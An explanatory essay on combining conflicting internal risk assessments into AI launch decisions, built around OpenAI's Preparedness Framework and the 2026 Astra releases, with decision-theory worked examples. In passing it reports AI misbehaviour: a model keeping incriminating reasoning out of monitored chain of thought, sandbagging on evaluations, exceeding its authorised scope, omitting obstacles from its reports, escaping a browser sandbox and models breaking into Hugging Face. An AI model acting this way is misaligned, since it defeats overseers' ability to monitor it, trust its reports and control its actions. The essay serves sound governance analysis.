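# Turning conflicting internal risk assessments into one AI launch decision

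## What has to be combined, and why the rule matters

A launch decision is an AI developer's choice to release a new model, to hold it, or to release it with restrictions on who may use it and for what. Before choosing, the developer asks the staff who tested the model, specialists in cyberattacks or biological weapons, and sometimes outside assessors how dangerous release would be. A reviewer is anyone whose judgement of the risk feeds into the decision. Reviewers often disagree, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more, but the developer still has to make one decision. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns their judgements into one estimate or one choice.

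OpenAI faced this choice three times in the autumn of 2026, with successive versions of a model named Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced a restricted release that at first gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. At the end of September, it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement carried in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

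By then the arguments behind such decisions had reached the press. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. Some insiders thought researchers could still work out how to control the most advanced models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones altogether. The article is good evidence that this split exists but poor evidence of its size, because the sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't say how many people held each view.

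### What reaches the meeting

Test results are the most concrete part of the file. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Staff worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so they built a second set of tasks from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. In a test of its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

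None of these percentages is a probability of harm. To estimate that probability, a reviewer has to judge who would attack, how often, what the other safeguards would catch and how much damage would follow, and then put a number on the chance that release leads to a defined harm within a defined time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's procedure for its gravest risks, defines the harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the framework, staff are asked to assess the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, but they don't have to give a number. OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

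A company that wants probabilities therefore has to ask for them and specify the period they cover. If the risk stays constant, a reviewer who puts the chance of severe harm at 1% over three months agrees with one who puts it at 18% over five years, because twenty quarters at 1% each give 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Some reviewers send only a recommendation to release or to hold. This is quick to read and easy to count, but it omits how sure the reviewer was, so a recommendation from someone who put the risk at 1.9% looks the same as one from someone who put it at 0.1%.

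The file also contains judgements on whether the safeguards suffice. The framework's test is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra's did. Besides judging safeguards sufficient or insufficient, the internal panel that advises OpenAI's leadership can ask for more testing or propose safer conditions of release. A safety case is a fuller version of the same judgement, set out as a structured argument from evidence to a claim about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* borrows the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, treats it as an aspiration, and applies it to training runs, not to releases. A written argument of this kind would be useful in a launch meeting because a reviewer who objects to it can point to the step that fails.

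These materials do not share a unit, so the company cannot average a benchmark score with a recommendation to hold. It must first decide whether to ask every reviewer for a probability, a yes or no, or an objection with reasons. That choice limits which aggregation rules it can use.

### Why reviewers disagree

Even when reviewers report honestly, they can disagree because they have seen different evidence, interpret the same evidence differently, or accept different amounts of risk. These disagreements look alike from the outside, since in each case one reviewer says "release" and another says "hold", but an aggregation rule does not handle them all equally well.

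Assessors who specialise will almost inevitably work from different evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how four outside organisations will use the access to internal systems that OpenAI gave them in November 2026. Apollo Research will use training data and records of flagged behaviour to study whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. If the four gave different estimates of one model's risk, much of the difference might come from the evidence each had seen.

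When reviewers disagree because they have seen different evidence, the remedy is to share the evidence before combining their estimates. Suppose one reviewer has watched a safeguard fail and four have not. Averaging the five estimates mixes one informed estimate with four uninformed ones, and a majority vote discards the informed one. Once the other four have seen the failure, they may change their minds. A formula for combining estimates is a fallback for when secrecy or lack of time prevents people from sharing evidence.

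Reviewers can also disagree about the same evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors inspect, and less likely to put anything incriminating there. A trusting reviewer concludes that Astra behaves better, while a suspicious one replies that a model that hides its intentions well would also draw fewer flags. OpenAI leans towards the trusting interpretation because the evasion appeared largely in tests where staff had instructed the model to evade. That is a fair point about how the model behaves unprompted, but it does not show what the model could do if it ever had a motive of its own.

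The same thing happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and nobody disputed the scores. But the commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, took them as bad news. He expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve, so he thinks an unchanged score means alignment is falling behind.

A risk estimate has several inputs that reviewers can dispute, and small differences in how they read the evidence for one input can greatly change the final number. For example, Astra did not refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests. If one reviewer expects monitoring to stop 99% of the attacks that get past the refusals and another expects it to stop 90%, the first will estimate that 0.085% of attempts succeed and the second 0.85%, a tenfold difference. These monitoring rates are invented, and real attackers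 may do better or worse than OpenAI's test prompts.

An aggregation rule is useful when people have seen the same material, talked it over and still disagree. It gives the company a figure to act on that reflects all their views, though it does not establish who was right. If all five reviewers relied on the same flawed test, their errors are correlated, and combining their estimates will not remove the shared error.

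Reviewers can agree on how risky a model is and still disagree about launching it, because they accept different levels of risk. Two reviewers may both put the chance of severe harm at 1%, but one may accept up to 2% and the other only up to 0.5%. Averaging their probabilities gives 1% again, which doesn't resolve their disagreement.

Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra includes such a dispute. CBS News reported a trade-off between keeping the model within its scope and keeping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models. Tests can measure how much persistence it gained and how far it fell short on scope, but someone has to decide how much persistence is worth a lapse in scope. Someone also has to set the standard of proof. OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest danger level in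 its framework. With the same evidence, a company that required proof of danger would not have slowed the release. Axios noted that Anthropic said that month that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Because the models and the evidence both differed, we can infer little from this contrast about the two companies' tolerance for risk.

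Complaints from staff often mix the two questions. Employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, which is a disagreement about facts. They also feared that executives would put profit before safety, which is a disagreement about what the company should accept. More tests might resolve the first complaint but would not resolve the second.

The company has to decide how much risk is acceptable by setting a release threshold, the probability of severe harm above which it holds the model. Otherwise, if reviewers vote on release, they set the acceptable risk by accident, because each applies a private threshold. Nobody can then separate the reviewers' risk estimates from their risk tolerances by looking at the tally. For example, a reviewer who estimates the risk at 3% and tolerates 5% votes to release, and so does one who estimates it at 0.3% and tolerates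 0.5%, although the first thinks the model is ten times as likely to cause severe harm.

### Two ways to be wrong

A company can err by releasing a model it should have held (a wrongful release) or by holding a model that was safe to release (a wrongful hold). Any rule that makes it easier to hold a model will reduce wrongful releases and increase wrongful holds, unless it also improves the underlying judgement.

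Wrongful holds do harm, and people who work on safety can be too quick to dismiss it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that even its restrictions on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to repair their own weaknesses. A full hold withholds everything for a while. GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra was a mistake, users went without an improved model for roughly two months, and OpenAI lost revenue.

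The loss from a wrongful release could be far larger than the loss from a wrongful hold. OpenAI's framework reserves its main categories for harms that are immediate or have no feasible remedy. A company can release a held model a month later, but it cannot recall a pathogen. The loss ratio expresses this asymmetry as the loss from a wrongful release divided by the loss from a wrongful hold.

Holding back a model does not eliminate the risk, either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For example, the OpenAI models that broke into the company Hugging Face in July were still being tested. Reviewers should therefore estimate how much risk release would add to the risk of keeping the model internal.

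Companies also learn slowly which error they are making. They never find out whether releasing a model they held back would have gone well, and they learn very little from a release that does no harm. Even with a 20% probability of severe harm, four releases in five would pass without it. A developer could therefore use a bad rule for years without seeing evidence that it was bad.

### Five rules and five estimates

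Most of the procedures that a company might use are versions or mixtures of these:

- Consensus: the reviewers talk until none of them maintains an objection, and nobody counts votes.
- Majority vote: each reviewer says release or hold, and the company does what more than half recommend.
- Veto: a reviewer has the formal right to hold the model alone, whatever the others think.
- Structured elicitation with pooling: the company draws estimates and reasons from each reviewer by a fixed procedure, such as the anonymous rounds of the Delphi method, and combines the estimates by a formula.
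- Calibration weights: the company combines the estimates but gives more weight to reviewers whose past probabilities have matched how often the events occurred.

Votes and vetoes need only a yes or no from each reviewer, but pooling and calibration weights need probabilities. When reviewers give probabilities, the company applies its release threshold once, to the combined figure, whereas in a vote each reviewer applies it separately.

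Suppose, here and in later calculations, that five reviewers put the probability of severe harm from releasing a model at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 20%. The company holds back any model above 2%, a threshold it derived from its loss ratio. It is unclear from these invented figures why the reviewer at 20% is so far from the rest. That person may have seen a test that the others missed, or may be a poor judge of small probabilities.

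If each reviewer applies the 2% threshold and the majority decides, the company releases the model. It holds the model back if it takes the plain average of the five estimates or gives every reviewer a veto.

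## How AI developers combine assessments now

OpenAI has published its procedure for turning test results into a launch decision. Staff write two reports on the model, and a panel of internal safety leaders reads them and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The published documents contain no rule for what the panel should do when its members disagree.

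OpenAI notes in its Preparedness Framework that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework influenced which risks it tracks. Companies with similar reports can still settle disagreements about them differently, so OpenAI's procedure is not evidence of how Anthropic, Meta or any other developer reaches a decision.

### From two reports to a recommendation

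The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers changes to existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them, if those changes make the earlier reports out of date. In unclear cases, the panel, called the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the framework applies.

The Capabilities Report comes first. Staff run automated tests, and for each one they choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached one of the framework's two danger levels, High or Critical. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical model could open an unprecedented route, for example by helping an expert develop a dangerous new biological weapon. Staff send the group the scores, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them.

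The group looks beyond the scores and makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study by outside assessors. Holistic judgment lets reviewers discount a test whose answers the model may have seen in training, which a fixed formula would count in full. But two panels could weigh the same evidence differently, and nobody could trace the difference to a particular step.

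If the model has reached a danger level, the group consults the Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to safeguards, and give evidence of how well those safeguards work. They also assess the remaining risk and note the report's limitations.

The framework comes close to setting a rule for combining this evidence. Staff can show that the safeguards suffice by showing that, for each plausible known route to severe harm, at least one accepted claim "sufficiently" addresses it. For misuse by customers, the accepted claims are that the model resists attempts to extract dangerous help, that monitoring catches the people who get through, or that only trustworthy people have access. A strong defence on one route therefore cannot make up for a missing defence on another.

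A route-by-route check can still understate the total risk. Suppose a model has five independent routes to severe harm, each with a remaining probability of 0.5%. The chance that at least one leads to severe harm is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. With a 2% release threshold, the model would pass if reviewers checked each route separately but be held if they combined the risks. The framework doesn't specify how to combine them, and a check of known routes leaves out the ones nobody has thought of.

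Once it has both reports, the group can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions. It can also ask for further evaluation, which is a natural response to disagreement but can settle only disputes about facts.

The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Reviewers can disagree about this too, because a release adds little risk if a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, and reviewers may judge that model's capabilities differently. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This instruction guards against unwarranted holds, but it doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable for a given reduction in risk.

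### When the panel disagrees

Appendix B of the framework describes how the group and OpenAI's leadership make decisions. It contains no voting rule, no quorum (a minimum number of members who must take part) and no procedure for passing on a minority view. The closest it comes to a rule for disagreement is one sentence saying that the chair makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG".

That sentence lets the chair settle disagreements but doesn't specify how the chair should use the other members' views. To recommend deployment, the group must be "confident" that the safeguards suffice, which could mean that every member is confident or only that most are. In the earlier five-reviewer example, a chair who follows the majority would recommend deployment, but one who requires unanimity or uses the average estimate of 4.9% would not.

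A chair could also rely on personal judgement alone. The recommendation would then depend on who is chair, because three of the five reviewers would recommend deployment and two would not. OpenAI expects the role to rotate, so the next chair could make a different recommendation from the same file even if no member had changed their mind. Appendix B allows any of these methods and doesn't require the chair to use the same one each time.

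OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI intends these terms to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, and a varied panel is less likely to make correlated errors. But a member who wants another term has a reason to avoid becoming known for objections. If several members soften their estimates for that reason, no method of combining the estimates will recover their original judgments.

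The group then sends its recommendation to the chief executive or their delegate, who can accept or reject it. The group must also send its rationale and "any applicable risks". The chair could use this to report that one reviewer put the probability at 20%, but Appendix B doesn't require this. A unanimous recommendation could therefore look much the same to the chief executive or delegate as one the chair made against two objections.

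Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". If the five reviewers cannot agree on a recommendation, their deadlock does not block the launch, and the chief executive weighs the dispute and decides whether to release the model.

The board is the last check. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said its board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases. The committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI said the committee reviewed the criteria for judging whether an earlier model, o1, was fit to launch, as well as the results of its safety tests.

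Appendix B does not require the committee to finish a review before release. A late review matters more for releases than for holds, because the board cannot undo an attack that has already happened. The power to reverse a decision is also of limited use if the board never learns that reviewers disagreed.

Any employee, including those outside the group, can raise a concern about a possible breach of the framework or about how the company is applying it. They can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material. This process can alert the company to a missed test or a skipped step, but it doesn't add the employee's own risk estimate to the group's.

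### What changed in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers risks that include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. A reviewer using the lower threshold will usually give a higher probability for the same model, so a company combining estimates has to tell all reviewers which definition to use.

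The new document brings OpenAI closer to asking for numerical estimates. Under it, the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It also sorts models into three tiers by capability. Tiers are easier to agree on than probabilities, but harder to combine. If one reviewer puts a model in tier 2 and another puts it in tier 3, the company must choose between them because tiers can't be averaged. OpenAI has sometimes chosen the higher level when it could not rule out that a model had reached it, which favours the more worried reviewer in such disputes.

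OpenAI must record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts. The document adds no voting rule or quorum, and refers back to Appendix B for details of how deployment decisions work. It does add the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as an overseer of these risks for the purposes of EU law. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

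OpenAI may have a rule that it has not published. The *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework that EU rules call for, and the fuller text could contain a voting procedure. The group could also have a charter, or a settled habit such as talking until nobody objects. But outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI followed a private rule for a particular launch, including when the launch was urgent.

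OpenAI described further changes on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company divides a model's life into research, use by its own employees and release to outsiders, and it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A model must therefore pass at least two reviews before release. Suppose, for illustration, that each review misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and stops a safe one 10% of the time. If the reviews' errors are independent, both miss a dangerous model 9% of the time, but at least one stops a safe model 19% of the time. If both rely on the same flawed test, the second review may catch nothing that the first one missed. In practice, the later review also has to cover a wider set of users.

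The company also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This may be no weaker than the Preparedness Framework, which makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. The November wording covers decisions during research as well as launches, and the framework never required the group to review all of those. The post also lists safety cases among OpenAI's new processes, but someone still has to decide whether an objection to one is serious enough to hold the model.

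OpenAI may be preparing a larger revision of the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the November release, still used the framework's categories. The April 2025 text therefore seems to be the latest public account of how the group and leadership decide.

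OpenAI's framework contains no standard for the safeguards that a model at the Critical level needs. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, and the framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified a standard. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity and, in the same announcement, described the safeguards it considered necessary. Without a standard agreed in advance, reviewers have to decide what counts as sufficient while they judge whether a particular model meets it.

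### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra shows how little an outsider can learn about how a decision was reached. Saachi Jain's statement, carried by CBS News, attributed the hold to the model's trouble staying within its authorised scope and its shortcomings in reporting its work to users. Jain contrasted these faults with the model's greater persistence.

Jain described both a bar that the model missed and a trade-off between scope and persistence, which suggest different rules. A bar requires the model to reach a minimum on each measure, while a trade-off lets a gain on one measure make up for a shortfall on another. Suppose an old model scores 96 out of 100 on scope and 70 on persistence, while its successor scores 93 and 90. A company that weighed the two equally would release the successor, because the average rises from 83 to 91.5. A company that required at least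 95 on scope would hold it back. Jain's description is consistent with OpenAI having set a minimum for scope, or having weighed the two measures and given scope more weight.

It's also unclear which process produced the hold. The Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the framework, failure to follow instructions matters mainly as evidence that the safeguards against a misaligned model are weak. The Safety Advisory Group could have found those safeguards insufficient, or the safety systems team could have applied a separate standard before the group made any finding. In the statement carried by CBS News, Jain didn't describe a vote, a probability of harm or a recommendation from the group, so we don't know whether the reviewers agreed, whether one changed the others' minds, or whether leadership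 overruled a recommendation to release. The hold is evidence that OpenAI will delay a model over its behaviour, but not that its method of combining judgements works well.

More is public about GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI published a system card with it. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The two decisions may still be consistent, since GPT-6.2 Astra could be worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect but better than GPT-6.1 Astra. An outsider would need all three models' scores and the minimum OpenAI required to check this.

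The card also contains conflicting assessments. According to thezvi's review, OpenAI's own tests of biological ability showed a slight decline on tasks for the High level and a small net gain on tasks for the Critical level. Of the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two leading experts judged the model weak overall at coming up with threats. On cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier, but the testing firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

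OpenAI placed the model at the High level for biology and the Critical level for cybersecurity. Both findings can be right, because a model can get better at laboratory problems without getting better at inventing threats. An average would hide that difference. To combine the findings, a reviewer would first have to ask which ability matters most to an attacker, and then how much each result should change the estimated probability of harm.

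Thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and performed below its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. If so, the lower scores are not independent evidence of lower risk, because they share a cause. The Preparedness Framework suggests that evaluators either find a test method that overcomes sandbagging or use a cautious upper bound on what the model could do. That would give Sequitur's result more weight than a plain average would. But thezvi offers sandbagging only as his best explanation of the pattern, and he doubts that the model has reached the Critical level for biology.

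## Set the release threshold from the two possible losses

Under OpenAI's framework, reviewers judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so each reviewer has to decide how small a risk is small enough. A company can replace that phrase with a number if it estimates the loss from each kind of mistake.

Let L be the loss from a wrongful release, H the loss from a wrongful hold, and p the probability that release leads to severe harm. Releasing the model has an expected loss of pL, because the company suffers L only if the harm happens. Holding it has an expected loss of (1 − p)H, because the hold is a mistake only if the model was safe. Release is the better choice when pL is smaller than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

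p < H / (H + L)

The right-hand side is the release threshold. If L = 49H, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%, the figure the five reviewers used earlier.

Medical decision theory uses the same formula to find the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. They note that it is not widely used in clinical practice. If "treat" means "hold the model" and B is the loss that a correct hold avoids, the two formulas are identical.

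### Estimating the losses

The threshold depends only on the loss ratio, so the company can measure both losses in money, lives or any other common unit. If a two-month hold would cost $4 billion in lost benefits and the harm would cost $200 billion, the loss ratio is 50 and the threshold is just under 2%. A ratio of 9 would give a threshold of 10%, and a ratio of 999 would give 0.1%. An infinite ratio would give a threshold of zero, so the company could never release a model that carried any risk.

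The company also has to decide whose losses to count. Most of the $200 billion would fall on outsiders, while much of the $4 billion might be the company's own revenue. If the company counted only the harm it expected to bear, say $20 billion, its threshold would rise to 4/24, or about 17%. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman describe how firms adopt a risky technology at the wrong rate when they do not bear all the damage it does to society.

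Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. Suppose reviewers estimate a 15% chance that a model could help make a dangerous pathogen, and a 20% chance that this ability would lead to an attack. The probability of severe harm is 3%, which is above the 2% threshold, so the company should hold the model. But if someone also cuts L to a fifth, reasoning that most dangerous abilities never lead to an attack, the threshold rises to 9.3% and the model passes. To avoid this, the company should ask reviewers for the probability of the harm itself and set L at the full loss if it happens.

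### When the company can wait for a test

The formula assumes that the company must choose between release and hold today, but usually the company can also run another test and decide afterwards. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year, developed the idea that being able to use later information has a value of its own, called option value, or quasi-option value in environmental economics. For example, a landowner who builds on wild land can't restore it after learning that it was valuable, but one who waits can still build later.

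An irreversible choice therefore has to be better than waiting and then choosing, which is a higher bar than being better than never acting. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) analyzed a partly hypothetical case about land in Mexico where a wild, perennial relative of maize grows. They put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at $0.76 billion. Still, the option value was $0.33 billion, so immediate development made sense only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. This result does not depend on risk aversion.

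Delay has this value only if someone can resolve the uncertainty in the meantime, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains. A reviewer who asks for more time should therefore be able to name a result that would change the decision.

Suppose that L = 49H and that a further test costs 0.2H, including the delay. It catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones, and the company follows the result. The expected loss from testing first, in units of H, is the cost of the test, plus the loss from dangerous models that it misses, plus the loss from safe models that it stops:

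0.2 + 0.3 × 49p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

The table compares this with the other two choices, with the losses again in units of H.

| Probability of severe harm | Release now | Hold | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 2.45 | 0.95 | 1.03 |

The best choice is to release if the probability of severe harm is 0.3%, test if it is 1% and hold if it is 5%. At 1%, a pass would lower the probability to about 0.3% and a failure would raise it to 6.6%, so the result would determine whether to release or hold. At 0.3%, even a test that caused no loss itself would reduce the expected loss by only 0.003H, because the model is very likely safe and the test might wrongly stop its release. At 5%, such a test would reduce the expected loss by 0.12H, which is less than the loss from running this one.

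Testing first is best when the risk is between about 0.87% and 4.5%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two similar cut-offs for medicine, between which the doctor should order a test before deciding on treatment. For a launch, the option to test lowers the risk below which immediate release is best from 2% to about 0.87%. It also raises the risk above which an outright hold is best from 2% to about 4.5%, so a model with a 3% risk should now be tested instead of held.

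This changes the result for the five reviewers, whose estimates were 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 20%. If each applies the two cut-offs, two recommend release, two recommend a test and one recommends a hold. There is no longer a majority for release, although nobody has changed their estimate. The plain average of 4.9% still leads to a hold, but it is only just above the cut-off for one.

### Releasing in stages

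A company can also release a model to a few users, watch what happens and then widen access. OpenAI began this way with Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to expand access for defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It said it expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended. OpenAI could loosen them later, but tightening them after an attack would not undo the damage.

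For a launch decision, a harm is best treated as irreversible if the company could no longer prevent most of it after seeing the first signs. The definition needs to be this narrow because any loss is irreversible in a sense, as Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Time runs in one direction, so users who wait two months for a safe model never get those months back.

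Staging helps only if the company is free to stop. According to earlier work cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if the firm has a credible right to decide later, a limit on what it can lose in the meantime, and a meaningful decision still to make. A staged release does not meet these conditions if it will expand on a fixed date regardless of what the testers find.

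A company may also have reason to release sooner in order to learn. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that the landowner could learn about the land without developing it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that some harms come to light only when people use the technology. Its model has two periods. If each period brings a benefit of 1 and a possible damage of 50, then without any learning, release is worthwhile up to a 2% probability of harm. Now suppose that a full release reveals any harm by the end of the first period, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the company can withdraw the model, a full release is worthwhile up to a probability of about 3.7%. If it can't, an immediate full release is best only below about 1.1%, and just above that a partial release does better.

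*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. Its regulator doesn't know how a firm learns about a technology and suspects that the firm cares too little about harm. The regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. A company's safety panel could set a similar cap for its product teams, although that goes beyond the paper's model. Every increase in scale is permanent in the model, so the cap protects people by slowing expansion but doesn't make it reversible.

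A first stage without incidents can be weak evidence of safety. In Gans's model, a release at 5% of full scale has a 5% chance of revealing a harm if one exists. If the initial probability of harm was 1%, an uneventful first stage lowers it only to 0.95%.

Staging fails if the harm is sudden. If one user's misuse could start an epidemic, the first warning may be the epidemic itself, and withdrawing the model would achieve little. Staging also fails if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it. People can copy the weights and remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. A company that plans to publish weights should therefore judge the first stage as an irreversible release.

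### When nobody can defend a single probability

These calculations need a value for p, and the reviewers may have no good reason to prefer one value to another. This doesn't matter when every credible estimate supports the same decision. In the testing example, the company should release if every credible estimate is below 0.87% and hold if every one is above 4.5%. But the five estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, so the company needs a rule for deciding when estimates differ this much.

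Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 called maxmin expected utility. The company lists every probability it considers credible, works out the worst expected result of each choice across the list, and picks the choice whose worst result is least bad. With the five estimates, the worst expected loss is 9.8H for releasing and 3.2H for testing first, both at a probability of 20%. For holding, it is 1.0H, at 0.1%, because a hold is most likely to be a mistake when the model is probably safe. A company using this rule would therefore hold the model.

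The objection is that the worst credible estimate determines the decision. Without the 20% estimate, the worst losses would be 1.47H for release, 0.74H for testing and 1.0H for holding, so the company would test. One reviewer's estimate therefore changes the decision from testing to holding, and the result would be the same if four colleagues agreed with it. The reviewers then have to agree on whose estimates are credible, which can be just as hard.

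Supporters of the worst-case rule can reply that averaging the five estimates also requires a judgement, because it gives each reviewer equal weight whether or not they deserve it. The rule seems easiest to defend when the reviewer with the highest estimate has described a specific way the system could cause harm, and the other reviewers have examined it and can't dismiss it. It is much harder to defend when that reviewer can offer only a general sense of alarm.

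Planning for the worst credible case also causes losses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who promises to cap both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development without knowing how productive safety research is. The promises must hold at every productivity the regulator can't rule out. In the paper's main scenario, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services under one plan built for a pessimistic case. If the regulator knew that productivity matched the scenario's central value, the plan of a similar kind with the smallest loss would lose them 4.1%. The difference roughly measures the value of better evidence. But Gan takes the inputs from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

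### Who has to prove what

A company also needs a default for when the evidence is too thin to support a finding either way. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better methods.

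OpenAI applied this standard to Astra in August 2026. The Critical level for cybersecurity covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of tests, that it could not rule out this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

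On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Fortune (2026) noted that Astra was the first model at that level that the company planned to release. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent more than three weeks working on a Critical model under weaker controls. But one success isn't enough to show that the standard is well set. We would also need to know how often OpenAI had treated a model as dangerous and later found that it wasn't.

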